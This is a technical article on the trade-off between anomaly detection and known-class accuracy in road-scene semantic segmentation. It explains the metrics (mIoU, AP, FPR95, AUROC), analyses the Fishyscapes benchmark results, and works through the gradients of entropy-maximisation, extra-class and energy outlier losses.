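# The trade-off between anomaly detection and known-class accuracy in road-scene segmentation

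## Known classes, anomalies and the two scores

In semantic segmentation, a neural network assigns every pixel of an image to one of a fixed list of known classes, such as road, car or person. Automated driving systems use it to map the vehicle's surroundings from camera images. No list covers everything that can appear on a street, so researchers have built detectors that flag anomalies, which are objects outside the known classes, such as a mattress, a deer or a fallen crate. Some of these detectors require changes to the segmentation network itself, which can create a trade-off because the altered network may label the known classes less accurately than before.

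### How a pixel gets its label

For each pixel the network computes one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The probabilities sum to one, and the pixel gets the label of the most probable class. For example, if the only classes were road, sidewalk and car, with logits of 4, 2 and 1, their probabilities would be about 84%, 11% and 4%, and the pixel would be labeled road.

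This procedure has no "none of these" output. With 19 classes, the largest probability is always at least 1/19, or about 5%, so the procedure picks a known class even where the evidence favours none. Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, because only the differences between them affect the probabilities. Logits of −6, −8 and −9, for example, give exactly the same probabilities as 4, 2 and 1. An object that matches every class badly can therefore still be labelled "person" with high confidence if it matches the other classes even worse.

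*The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a street scene containing a tiger, which a state-of-the-art network labelled "person" with high confidence. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) describes such overconfidence as a general tendency of segmentation networks. This makes anomaly detection harder, because a search for low-confidence pixels can miss objects like the tiger.

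Some later networks classify regions instead of individual pixels. *Per-Pixel Classification is Not All You Need for Semantic Segmentation* (2021) describes a design that proposes a number of regions, each with its own mask, and then classifies each region as a whole. The class list for regions has an extra entry, "no object", which lets the network discard a proposed region but is not a class for unfamiliar objects. A matrix multiplication then combines the masks with their class predictions, so each pixel still ends up with a known label.

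### Cityscapes and its void label

Most networks in this field take their known classes from Cityscapes, a dataset recorded from a moving vehicle in 50 cities, mainly German ones (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016, *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*). Annotators outlined everything in 5,000 of the images by hand, which took more than an hour and a half per image. They used 30 classes, of which 19 count in the evaluation. Eight of the 19 are people and vehicles: person, rider, bicycle, motorcycle, car, bus, truck and train. The other eleven make up the setting: road, sidewalk, building, fence, wall, traffic light, traffic sign, pole, sky, terrain and vegetation. Caravans and guard rails are also annotated, but the benchmark excludes them because they are too rare.

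Annotators label anything that fits no other class as void. This includes animals, luggage, movable bins, street lights, the backs of traffic signs, and anything too distant or too hidden to identify. The boundaries are sometimes odd. A person on a horse is a "rider", which is a known class, while the horse is void because it is an animal. When two annotators independently labelled the same 30 images, they agreed on 96% of pixels. Agreement rose to 98% when Cordts and colleagues excluded pixels that either annotator had marked void, so a good part of the disagreement involved void.

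Void pixels do not count towards the benchmark score, and they contributed no gradient when Cordts and colleagues trained their baseline networks. A dog on a Cityscapes pavement thus appears in the training images, but the label the network predicts for it affects neither the training loss nor the score.

Chan and colleagues point out that void regions are not strictly anomalies, since they occur in the training images. The boundaries of the known classes are also unclear, as with whether a rickshaw counts as a car. Papers also define "anomaly" differently. Chan and colleagues use it for an object that fits none of the class definitions, so a car in an unheard-of colour does not qualify. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, call such objects "out-of-distribution" and keep "anomaly" for odd specimens within a known distribution,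 such as an atypical type of vehicle. Chan and colleagues' definition is more convenient here because the trade-off concerns objects for which no correct label exists.

### Scoring the known classes

The standard measure of segmentation quality is intersection over union, or IoU. For one class it is

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

where TP counts the pixels that the network correctly gives to the class, FP the pixels that it wrongly gives to the class, and FN the pixels of the class that it gives to something else. Cordts and colleagues total these counts over the whole test set before dividing. Suppose a network finds 900 car pixels, calls 50 other pixels "car", and misses 50 car pixels. The IoU for cars is 900/(900 + 50 + 50), or 0.90. Confusing two known classes costs twice, incidentally: a truck pixel labelled "car" is a false negative for trucks and a false positive for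 cars.

Closed-set mIoU is the average of the 19 class scores, excluding anomaly and void pixels. Every class counts equally, however many pixels it has. In a control experiment, Cordts and colleagues gave each position in the image the label most frequent there in the training data, without looking at the test image. This scored 80.0% on road, because the road is nearly always at the bottom of the picture. It scored zero on 13 of the other classes, each of which counts as much as road, so the mean was 10.1%.

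With equal weighting, a small drop in the mean can hide a large loss in one class. If one class out of 19 falls by 19 points and the others hold steady, the mean falls by one point. A reported loss of one point may therefore mean that every class got slightly worse, or that the network got much worse at a single class, such as bicycles.

Misclassifying the same number of pixels also lowers the IoU of a rare class more than that of a common one. Suppose two classes start with perfect scores, one with 10 million pixels and one with 100,000. If the network then assigns 10,000 pixels of each to another class, the IoU of the larger class drops by 0.1 points and that of the smaller class by 10 points. Within a single class, as Cordts and colleagues note, IoU favours objects that fill a large area of the image, so a network can miss distant pedestrians with little effect on its score for "person".

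### Scoring the anomalies

Alongside the label map, an anomaly detector produces a second map that gives each pixel an anomaly score, with higher scores for more suspicious pixels. The detector flags pixels that score above a chosen threshold, called the operating point. At a given threshold, precision is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, and recall is the share of anomalous pixels that are flagged. A lower threshold catches more anomalies but also raises more false alarms.

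Average precision (AP) summarizes performance across all thresholds as the area under the precision-recall curve. For example, suppose five pixels are ranked from highest to lowest anomaly score, and the first and third are anomalous while the rest belong to known classes. A threshold just low enough to flag the first anomaly gives a precision of 1. Lowering it to flag the second gives a precision of 2/3, because two of the three flagged pixels are anomalous. AP is the average of these two precisions, or 0.83.

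FPR95 is instead measured at a single threshold, set low enough to catch 95% of anomalous pixels. It is the share of known-class pixels that the detector wrongly flags at that threshold. In the five-pixel example, the detector has to catch both anomalies, and in doing so it wrongly flags one of the three known-class pixels, so FPR95 is 33%. Better detectors have higher AP and lower FPR95. Blum and colleagues rank methods by AP and also report FPR95, reasoning that false alarms at high recall matter for safety.

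An older alternative is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate. The area under it, AUROC, is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. A common criticism is that it makes detectors of rare things look better than they are. If there are 3,000 anomalous pixels among a million known-class ones, a detector that catches 95% of the anomalies while flagging 5% of the known-class pixels looks excellent on a ROC curve. But it has flagged 2,850 anomalous pixels and 50,000 known-class ones, so only about 5% of the pixels it flags are anomalous.

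Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, make the same point with 20 cases. They hold recall at 0.6 and the false positive rate at 0.4, and change the mix from ten positives and ten negatives to five and fifteen. Precision falls from 0.6 to 0.33, but the point on the ROC plot stays in place because it depends only on recall and the false positive rate. Road scenes are far more imbalanced. Chan and colleagues report that in the Fishyscapes validation set of real images, anomalies cover 0.23% of pixels and known classes cover 81.13%, with the rest void.

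Class imbalance alone, however, does not determine whether AP or AUROC is the better measure. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove that AUROC and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve, which AP measures) weight false alarms differently. AUROC equals one minus the average false positive rate, taken over thresholds set at the scores of the true positives. AUPRC takes a similar average but divides each false positive rate by the share of all cases that score above that threshold. In AUPRC, a given false positive rate thus weighs a hundred times as much at a threshold that flags 0.1% of pixels as at one that flags 10%. AP gives most weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking, while AUROC weights every misordered neighbouring pair equally. McDermott and colleagues accordingly recommend AUPRC where false alarms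 are the more harmful error, and AUROC where misses are. They also answer the complaint that AUROC's values look flattering, arguing that a measure for comparing models should be judged by which improvements raise it most, not by how high its values are.

Both kinds of error are serious in driving, since a missed obstacle can cause a crash and a car that brakes for shadows is hardly usable. So the reason for using AP here should be the harm that confident false alarms do when anomalies are rare, not rarity alone. AP also needs to be paired with a metric that reflects performance on hard-to-find anomalies, which FPR95 roughly does.

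AP scores are hard to compare across datasets because a detector that guesses at random gets an AP equal to the share of anomalous pixels. That baseline is about 0.3% on the Fishyscapes validation images. It is about 14% on RoadAnomaly21, a dataset from Chan and colleagues in which animals and odd vehicles often fill much of the picture. An AP of 20% is therefore far better than guessing on Fishyscapes but only slightly better on RoadAnomaly21. AP and FPR95 are also both computed over pixels, so a cow near the camera can outweigh a dozen distant boxes. Chan and colleagues therefore add measures that count connected regions.

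### Where the anomaly score comes from, and where the loss can enter

Researchers obtain an anomaly score by retraining the segmentation network, fine-tuning part of it, or computing the score from a trained network without changing its weights.

Some detectors require retraining the segmentation network. Blum and colleagues trained one network with void as an additional output class and used the score of that class as the anomaly score. To another network they added dropout layers, which switch off random parts of the network, and measured how much the predictions varied over repeated passes. Both methods label the road with a different network from the one ordinary training would have produced.

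Fine-tuning takes a network that already segments well and trains it further, often on outlier data. Shoeb and colleagues describe a common method in which objects from a general image collection are pasted into driving scenes and the network is trained to respond to them differently from known classes. Researchers can restrict the update to a few layers. Any update to weights that feed the class logits can still change the labels of ordinary pixels, though presumably less than full retraining would.

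A post-hoc detector does not change any of those weights. It may treat a low top softmax probability as suspicious. It may instead measure how far the network's internal features lie from those of the training images, either by comparing them with the nearest stored examples or by using a separate model of the training features' density. Such a detector may still need its own training, and even outlier data. One variant that Blum and colleagues tested uses a small set of images with anomalies to set how much each layer counts. Using outlier data is separate from altering the network, and their results table has a column for each.

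Freezing the network's weights guarantees that closed-set mIoU stays the same, which rules out one kind of loss in the trade-off. Blum and colleagues reported losses of this kind, of up to ten points, in 2019. They computed closed-set mIoU on the original Cityscapes validation images without applying any anomaly threshold, so only a change in the network could have lowered it.

If a vehicle uses the anomaly score to override the label of every pixel above the threshold, each false alarm on a correctly labelled car pixel turns a true positive for "car" into a false negative. This can happen whether the network is frozen or retrained. Closed-set mIoU does not count these errors, and neither do AP and FPR95, which do not measure the final label map at the operating point the vehicle would use. Open-IoU does count them, because it is computed after the system has relabelled flagged pixels as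 "anomaly". A method that avoids losing known-class accuracy when the weights change may therefore still lose it when the detector overrides the labels.

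## What Fishyscapes measured

Researchers at ETH Zürich put the Fishyscapes benchmark online in August 2019. It tests anomaly detectors on driving scenes and lists the closed-set mIoU of each detector's segmentation network. In *Fishyscapes*, the workshop paper with the first results, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues attributed mIoU losses of up to ten points to the special training that some of the better detectors need.

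### The network and the test images

Every detector in the comparison builds on DeepLabv3+, a segmentation network from Google. Google Research's *Semantic Image Segmentation with DeepLab in TensorFlow* (2018) announced the release of the network's code and models already trained on Cityscapes. The unchanged network has an mIoU of 80.3% on the Cityscapes validation images. Some detectors use its outputs or internal features directly. For four others, Blum and colleagues trained altered versions of the network and measured their mIoU on the same images.

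Fishyscapes tested anomaly detection on separate images. The Static test set has 1,000 Cityscapes scenes with objects pasted in from Pascal VOC, a general image collection. The objects come from twelve categories missing from Cityscapes, such as cows, boats and sofas, and appear at random sizes and positions. The Web set is made the same way, but with objects from internet searches. Blum and colleagues planned to renew it every three months so that nobody could tune a detector to it. Lost and Found has 275 real photographs, taken in housing areas, industrial areas and large parking lots, of small objects lying on the road.

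Anomalies make up about 2.5% of the scored pixels in Static and 0.3% in Lost and Found, so a given AP is a better result on Lost and Found than on Static.

### Four ways of changing the network

Three of the four altered networks use void pixels from Cityscapes as outlier data. Blum and colleagues did not train on Pascal VOC objects because a detector is supposed to work without advance information about what the anomalies will look like.

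The mildest change is entropy maximisation. The entropy of a pixel's class probabilities is

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

The entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest, about 2.94 for 19 classes, when all classes are equally likely. Training raises the entropy on void pixels so that the network learns to spread probability evenly across the classes for objects outside the 19 classes. The entropy then serves as the anomaly score, and the network keeps its 19 outputs.

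The void classifier instead adds a twentieth output for void and uses its score as the anomaly score. An unfamiliar object should score high if it resembles the assorted things that Cityscapes annotators labelled void.

Bayesian DeepLab, the network with dropout layers, uses no outlier data and processes each image several times. If $p^t$ is the set of class probabilities from pass $t$, and $\bar p$ is their average over $T$ passes, the anomaly score is the mutual information

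$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p^t)$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much the passes disagree. Suppose two passes both give a pixel a 50% chance of being road and a 50% chance of being sidewalk. Their average is uncertain, but $I$ is zero because they agree. If one pass gives road a probability of 100% and the other gives sidewalk 100%, the average is the same 50–50 split but $I$ is 0.69. In an early version of the preprint, mutual information detected the pasted objects better than the entropy of the average did, with an AP of 48.7 compared with 38.7.

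Dirichlet DeepLab uses the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. It turns each logit $z_c$ into a concentration $\alpha_c = e^{z_c}$. Together, the concentrations define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. High concentrations narrow the distribution around one set, which represents high confidence in that set, while concentrations of 1 make all sets equally likely. Adding 3 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but multiplies the concentrations by about 20, which makes the distribution much narrower.

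The training loss has three terms. The first pulls known-class pixels towards a narrow Dirichlet distribution with a total concentration of 100, nearly all of it on the correct class. The second pulls void pixels towards the flat Dirichlet distribution, and the third is the ordinary classification loss. The anomaly score is the entropy of the Dirichlet distribution. The labels still come from softmax, because the mean of a Dirichlet distribution is $\alpha_c / \sum_k \alpha_k$, which is the softmax formula. Any loss of accuracy on the known classes must therefore come from the training.

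### The results of 2019

The table gives the main results from the workshop paper, in percent. The embedding methods, including nearest-neighbour density, are post-hoc detectors that use the network's internal features.

| Detector | Closed-set mIoU | Static AP | Static FPR95 | Lost and Found AP | Lost and Found FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unchanged network** | | | | | |
| Random guessing | 80.3 | 2.5 | 95.0 | 0.3 | 95.0 |
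| Highest softmax probability | 80.3 | 12.9 | 39.8 | 1.8 | 44.8 |
| Softmax entropy | 80.3 | 15.4 | 39.8 | 2.9 | 44.8 |
| Nearest-neighbour density | 80.3 | 44.0 | 20.2 | 3.5 | 30.0 |
| Embedding density, one layer | 80.3 | 40.9 | 21.3 | 3.0 | 32.9 |
| Embedding density, weighted layers | 80.3 | 57.2 | 13.4 | 4.7 | 24.4 |
| Embedding density, minimum over layers | 80.3 | 62.1 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 47.2 |
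| **Altered network** | | | | | |
| Entropy maximisation on void | 79.0 | 27.5 | 23.6 | 1.7 | 30.6 |
| Void classifier | 70.4 | 45.0 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 22.1 |
| Bayesian DeepLab | 73.8 | 48.7 | 15.5 | 9.8 | 38.5 |
| Dirichlet DeepLab | 70.5 | 31.3 | 84.6 | 34.3 | 47.4 |

The void classifier lost the most accuracy on the known classes. Its mIoU fell by 9.9 points, or 12% of the original score. Dirichlet DeepLab lost 9.8 points, Bayesian DeepLab 6.5 and entropy maximisation 1.3. Because mIoU is an average over the 19 classes, the void classifier's loss could mean that it nearly stopped recognising two or three of them.

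Methods that lost more known-class accuracy did not reliably detect anomalies better. Dirichlet DeepLab and the void classifier lost almost the same amount, but Dirichlet DeepLab had more than three times the AP on Lost and Found and a clearly lower AP on Static. Bayesian DeepLab beat the void classifier on both Static measures while losing 3.4 points less. Compared with taking the entropy of the unchanged network, entropy maximisation lowered AP on Lost and Found from 2.9 to 1.7 but improved FPR95 from 44.8 to 30.6. It therefore flagged fewer known-class pixels when catching nearly all anomalies, but included more known-class pixels among those it scored as most anomalous.

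Dirichlet DeepLab had the best AP on Lost and Found by a wide margin, but to catch 95% of anomalous pixels it had to flag 47.4% of known-class ones, slightly more than softmax entropy did on the unchanged network. On Static it had to flag 84.6%, not far below the 95% that random guessing would flag. It evidently ranked some anomalies very high and others very low.

On Static, there was essentially no trade-off. Frozen embedding density had both the highest AP, 62.1, and the lowest FPR95, 13.4, although with different variants, and it did not reduce known-class accuracy. On Lost and Found, its AP was at most 4.7, behind Bayesian DeepLab, the void classifier and Dirichlet DeepLab, all of which had lost at least 6.5 points of mIoU. Retraining had a smaller advantage in FPR95, where embedding density with weighted layers reached 24.4 and the void classifier 22.1. Blum and colleagues fitted the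 layer weights on the Lost and Found validation images, which gave embedding density some advantage.

The results on the two test sets thus conflict on whether altering the network is worthwhile, and there is reason to trust Static less. Between March and June 2019, Blum and colleagues improved how they blended pasted objects into the Web images, using steps such as matching colours and adding motion blur. The AP of embedding density (minimum over layers) fell from 78.9 to 41.9. The void classifier's AP rose from 52.9 to 56.8, becoming the highest, and Bayesian DeepLab's rose from 52.1 to 54.7. The pasted objects also changed, but in the 2021 journal edition Blum and colleagues concluded that the embedding methods had been picking up traces of the blending in the March images. Similar traces in Static may have helped those methods.

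Embedding density's Static scores also depended on tuning. In the early preprint, embedding density reached 64.6 and its single-layer version 55.4 on pasted objects, compared with 62.1 and 40.9 in the workshop paper. The figures for the void classifier, Bayesian DeepLab and Dirichlet DeepLab are identical in both versions, so the test images probably did not change. The scores changed because Blum and colleagues first chose the layer using pasted objects and later used real photographs instead. Freezing the network preserves its accuracy on the known classes, but the detector's score can still depend heavily on which anomalies were used for tuning.

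No detector in the comparison was accurate enough to use in a vehicle. The void classifier had the lowest FPR95 on Lost and Found, but it would still flag more than a fifth of ordinary pixels as anomalies when set to catch 95% of the anomalous ones.

### Known classes in fog and unfamiliar streets

Cityscapes validation images closely resemble the training images. The early preprint also reports mIoU on 185 harder images: foggy scenes, varied dashcam images from the WildDash collection, and 50 street photographs from the Mapillary Vistas dataset. Blum and colleagues assembled these images to test whether detectors could find misclassified pixels, but the mIoU figures also measure accuracy on the known classes.

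| Network | mIoU, Cityscapes validation | mIoU, harder images | Loss on harder images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 80.3 | 45.5 | – |
| Entropy maximisation on void | 79.0 | 35.8 | 9.7 |
| Void classifier | 70.4 | 32.3 | 13.2 |
| Bayesian DeepLab | 73.8 | 30.3 | 15.2 |
| Dirichlet DeepLab | 70.5 | 37.5 | 8.0 |

Entropy maximisation barely lowered mIoU on Cityscapes, but on the harder images it lowered it by 9.7 points, a fifth of the unchanged network's score. Bayesian DeepLab's drop was more than twice as large as on Cityscapes. Dirichlet DeepLab, which had lost nearly ten points on Cityscapes, did best of the four. With only 185 images, a rare class such as train may have only a handful of examples, so the exact order means little. But all four networks lost at least eight points, and a benchmark that measures mIoU only on familiar streets would miss most of the drop from entropy maximisation.

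### What the journal edition added

The 2021 journal edition has a new results table, dated December 2020, that includes detectors submitted by other teams. One, the outlier head, is an extra output branch that learns to separate known-class pixels from outlier data while the rest of the network learns segmentation. Another, SynBoost, combines the network's uncertainty with a comparison between the image and an artificial reconstruction of it.

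In 2019, Blum and colleagues found that detectors trained on outlier data did about as well as those trained without it on most of the test sets. In the journal edition, which included these submissions, the best detector on every test set used outlier data and beat every detector without it by at least 38%. The only outlier data used in 2019 were void pixels, so the earlier results were weak evidence about what richer outlier data could do.

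Second-hand figures indicate the size of the gap. Wizwand's *Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection on Fishyscapes FS Static*, a page on a website that collects benchmark results, lists the outlier head with an AP of 96.8 and an FPR95 of 0.3. Its entries for the void classifier, Dirichlet DeepLab and embedding density match the 2019 table, which gives some reason to trust the list. The outlier head did much worse on real photographs. Wizwand's *Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection on Fishyscapes FS LAF* lists it with an AP of 31.3, below Dirichlet DeepLab at 34.3 and the leader, SynBoost, at 43.2.

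Blum and colleagues name the outlier head and Bayesian DeepLab among the strong detectors whose special training reduces segmentation accuracy by up to 10%. But other teams implemented and trained the submitted detectors, so a difference in mIoU between a submission and Blum and colleagues' own baseline also reflects those teams' training choices.

Outlier data improves detection, but a detector can also do well without any change to the segmentation network. For the Web images of October 2020, Wizwand's *Anomaly Segmentation on Fishyscapes Web Oct. 2020 v1 (test)* lists an AP of 63.99 for the outlier head and 61.31 for a detector that required no retraining. Bayesian DeepLab had 35.8, Dirichlet DeepLab 30.02 and embedding density 29.16. Bayesian and Dirichlet DeepLab, the two altered networks from 2019, had lost 6.5 and 9.8 points of mIoU, yet both detected anomalies far less well than the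 detector that left its network frozen.

### How much of the loss came from anomaly detection?

A comparison can show that anomaly detection caused the accuracy losses only if the altered networks otherwise match the baseline. The obvious control is DeepLabv3+ retrained with its ordinary loss function, from the same starting weights and for the same number of steps as the altered networks. Blum and colleagues instead used Google's released model as the baseline, and their technical appendix shows that at least one altered network was trained differently from it.

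Bayesian DeepLab follows an earlier study in using Xception-65 as its backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image. The baseline uses the larger Xception-71. Bayesian DeepLab's backbone started from weights trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, and the network then trained for 90,000 steps on batches of 16 image crops, each 513 pixels square. Google's *model zoo*, a list of released DeepLab models, lists an mIoU of 78.79% on the Cityscapes validation images for an Xception network, presumably the 65-layer one. If that is the right comparison, the smaller backbone accounts for about 1.5 of the 6.5 points lost. The other five could come from the dropout layers, the rest of the training recipe, or both. The workshop paper's reference to "special losses" fits this network poorly, since its distinguishing feature is the added dropout.

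The same list shows how much evaluation settings matter. The Xception network's score rises from 78.79% to 80.42% when it processes the image at a finer internal resolution, at several scales and in mirrored form, and combines the results. This gain of 1.6 points is larger than the loss from entropy maximisation. Blum and colleagues do not specify these settings, and they give one mIoU figure per network with no measure of variation between training runs. They mention repetition only for nearest-neighbour density, where they averaged three fits on validation images because the search software gave varying results. Noise or different settings could therefore explain a loss of 1.3 points, but are much less likely to explain a loss of nearly ten.

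Dirichlet DeepLab offers better evidence that the training loss itself lowered accuracy. All its layers except the last started from the original DeepLab weights, so a poor starting point is unlikely to explain the 9.8-point fall. However, Blum and colleagues describe the training as unstable. They had to reduce the weight of both Dirichlet terms to a tenth before the network would learn to classify at all, and a variant with a different term for known-class pixels never converged. The fall may therefore be due more to the difficulty of optimising this particular loss on a large network than to anomaly detection in general.

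The void classifier had the largest loss, and its result is the hardest to interpret. The appendix gives neither its starting weights nor its training schedule. It is also unclear how Blum and colleagues computed its mIoU. Suppose the network gives a pixel on a car a 50% probability of void and a 45% probability of car. The pixel counts as a missed car pixel if void can be the final label, but as correct if only the 19 known classes can be, even though the network's weights are the same.

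The void classifier could apparently label a pixel void. Blum and colleagues call its results on the misclassification test meaningless because a high void score itself causes the misclassification that the score is supposed to detect, which can happen only if void is a possible label. If they computed mIoU the same way, some of the 9.9 points lost come from known-class pixels labelled void rather than from confusion between known classes. These false alarms don't require a threshold on the anomaly score, because void overrides a known label whenever it has the highest probability.

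These false alarms could explain the whole observed loss without being very common. Each one lowers the numerator of a class's IoU and leaves the denominator unchanged. If one in eight correctly labelled pixels in every class became void, and nothing else changed, mIoU would fall from 80.3% to about 70.3%. Recomputing mIoU without the void output would have shown whether false alarms caused the loss.

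Entropy maximisation is the closest thing to a control for the void classifier. Both networks learned from the same void pixels, but the entropy-trained one has no extra output to which known-class pixels could be assigned, and it lost only 1.3 points. If both had the same training recipe, which the appendix does not confirm, the recipe probably explains little of the void classifier's drop on Cityscapes. The remaining 8.6 points would then come from treating void as a class, whether because the network became worse at telling the known classes apart or because it labelled known objects void.

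## How outlier training changes known-class predictions

The gap between entropy maximisation and the void classifier on Fishyscapes suggests that the form of the outlier loss matters a good deal. A single training step shows why, and how training on a dog or a mattress can change the labels a model predicts for an empty road.

### One training step

Suppose a training program cuts a dog out of a photograph and pastes it onto the road in a Cityscapes image. The network computes 19 logits for every pixel. On known pixels, the program applies the ordinary classification loss, $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. On the dog's pixels, it applies an extra loss, which is high when the network treats them like any other part of the street. The program then adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the sum of the two losses. The network uses the same weights for every pixel, so an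 adjustment made for the dog also changes the logits of the road around it.

The gradient of a loss on a logit is the rate at which the loss grows as the logit rises. Training lowers a logit when its gradient is positive and raises it when the gradient is negative. For the ordinary loss, the gradient on the logit of class $j$ is $p_j - 1$ if $j is the correct class and $p_j$ otherwise, where $p_j$ is the predicted probability of class $j$. A road pixel with a probability of 0.95 for road has little influence on the weights, because its gradient on the road logit is only −0.05. A dog pixel with a probability of 0.9 for road has far more influence once an outlier loss applies to it.

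### Three losses for outlier pixels

The simplest outlier loss uses an extra anomaly class, added to the $K$ known classes, as the correct label for outlier pixels, as in the void classifier on Fishyscapes. The loss on each of these pixels is $-\log p_{K+1}$. Its gradient is $p_{K+1} - 1$ with respect to the anomaly logit and $p_j$ with respect to the logit of each known class $j$.

Entropy maximisation keeps the $K$ outputs and pulls each probability towards $1/K$. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020), in *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, used the loss

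$$L = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_j \log p_j = \log\sum_k e^{z_k} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_j z_j$$

The gradient on logit $j$ is $p_j - 1/K$, which is zero when all $K$ classes are equally likely.

A third loss acts on the energy of a pixel, $E = -\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$. Energy is high when the logits are low overall, so it reflects their overall level, which softmax discards. Raising the energy of outlier pixels means minimising $\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$, and the gradient on logit $j$ is $p_j$. *DenseHybrid* (Grcić, Bevandić and Šegvić, 2022) includes this term in its loss. *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2021) proposes PEBAL, which combines an extra class with a version of the energy loss that stops once the energy passes a set margin.

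Suppose that $K = 19$ and the network assigns a dog pixel a probability of 0.9 for "road", with the remaining 0.1 split equally among the other 18 classes. For the extra-class loss, the new output starts at 0.01 and those 18 classes share 0.09.

| Outlier loss | Gradient on known logit $j$ | Road | Each other known class | Extra class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | $p_j$ | 0.90 | 0.005 | −0.99 |
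| Entropy maximisation | $p_j - 1/19$ | 0.85 | −0.05 | – |
| Raising energy | $p_j$ | 0.90 | 0.006 | – |

All three losses push the road logit down hard. Entropy maximisation also raises the other 18 slightly, while the energy loss lowers everything.

The gradients of the energy and entropy losses differ by the same amount, 1/19, on every logit. Shifting all the logits equally leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the two losses produce the same labels if training updates only the network's last layer, by plain gradient descent and without a margin. Any difference between them in practice must come from changes to earlier layers, from the optimiser, or from margins and other added terms.

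The form of the entropy loss also affects training. The loss that Chan and colleagues used is lowest where entropy is highest, but its gradients differ from those of entropy itself. Maximising entropy directly would give a gradient of about 0.46 on the road logit in the example, instead of 0.85. At a road probability of 0.999, it would give 0.01 instead of 0.95, so training would barely correct the most confident errors.

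### From the dog to the road

The last layer of a typical segmentation network is linear. It multiplies a pixel's feature vector $h$ by a weight vector $w_j$ for each class, giving the logit $z_j = w_j \cdot h$ (plus a constant, which can be ignored here). One step on the dog pixel changes $w_j$ by $-\eta\, g_j\, h_{\text{dog}}$, where $g_j$ is the gradient on logit $j$ and $\eta$ is the step size. The logits of a real road pixel therefore change by

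$$\Delta z_j = -\eta\, g_j\, (h_{\text{dog}} \cdot h_{\text{road}})$$

The dot product in brackets is large when the same features respond strongly to both pixels, and zero when the pixels share no features.

Suppose one entropy-maximisation step lowers the dog's own road logit by 0.85 and raises the others by 0.05. Real steps are much smaller, but there are thousands of them. For a road pixel whose dot product with the dog is half the dog's dot product with itself, the logits change by half as much, so the lead of "road" over "sidewalk" shrinks by 0.45. A pixel in the middle of the lane, where that lead might be 5, keeps its label, but one beside the kerb, where it might be 0.3, becomes "sidewalk". Only the label change beside the kerb affects closed-set mIoU, although the probabilities change at both pixels.

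In many networks, a function replaces negative feature values with zero before the last layer. Dot products between the resulting features are never negative, so training that lowers the "road" score on outliers also lowers it to some degree on every real road pixel.

Outlier training should harm known classes most where outliers resemble them. The gradient is largest on the logit of the class that the network mistakes the outlier for, and the dot product is largest with real pixels that look like the outlier, so the two effects compound. Training on a dog that the network misclassifies as "person" lowers the "person" logit, most of all at pedestrians who share the dog's features. Failures shown in *RbA* (Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues, 2022) suggest which classes are at risk. Its detector mistakes boats and tractors for cars and trucks, distant animals for pedestrians, and a toy car for a real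 one. Comparing each class's IoU before and after outlier training would test this prediction directly.

The ordinary loss works against the damage from outlier training. If a road pixel's probability for road falls from 0.95 to 0.7, the gradient on its road logit grows in magnitude from −0.05 to −0.3, and training pushes the logit back up. When training also updates earlier layers, the features change too, so their dot product no longer determines the whole effect.

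### When an outlier and a known object look the same

Over many steps, training reaches a balance between the two losses. As an idealised example, suppose that some dog pixels and some road pixels have identical features, so the network must give them identical probabilities. Let $s$ be the outlier loss's share of the total weight on these pixels.

With entropy maximisation, the best compromise gives road a probability of $(1-s) + s/19$ and every other class $s/19$. At $s = 0.5$, road has 53% and each other class about 3%. Road stays the most probable class for any $s$ below 1, because the uniform target adds the same probability to every class. With an extra anomaly class, the best compromise gives road $1-s$ and anomaly $s$, so once $s$ exceeds one half, every real road pixel with those features is classified as an anomaly. The energy loss alone requires no compromise between labels, because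 training can lower all the logits by the same amount without changing the probabilities.

This fits the Fishyscapes result, where using void pixels to train an extra class reduced known-class accuracy far more than using them for entropy maximisation. Real networks cannot set the probabilities for each kind of pixel separately, so entropy maximisation still changes some labels. But a road pixel with flattened probabilities usually keeps its label, which leaves closed-set mIoU unchanged. Its entropy is higher, though, so a detector is more likely to flag it. Some of the harm from entropy maximisation may therefore appear as false alarms rather than as lower mIoU.

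### Entropy maximisation on two networks

Chan and colleagues tested entropy maximisation on a strong network and a weaker one. The strong one was DeepLabv3+ with weights released by Nvidia. They trained it for four more passes through the 2,975 Cityscapes training images, each time mixing in 297 randomly chosen photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They used these photographs whole instead of pasting objects into streets. The total loss was

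$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{known}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{outlier}}$$

with $\lambda = 0.9$, so the outlier loss had nine times the weight of the ordinary one. The weaker network, DualGCNNet, had 11 passes with $\lambda = 0.25$ and a learning rate one-tenth as high. The table gives scores in percent before and after this training.

| Measure | DeepLabv3+ | DualGCNNet |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-set mIoU, Cityscapes validation | 90 → 89 | 80 → 76 |
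| AP, Lost and Found | 46 → 76 | 36 → 51 |
| FPR95, Lost and Found | 35 → 9 | 30 → 12 |
| AP, Fishyscapes validation | 28 → 81 | 7 → 38 |
| FPR95, Fishyscapes validation | 18 → 5 | 46 → 21 |

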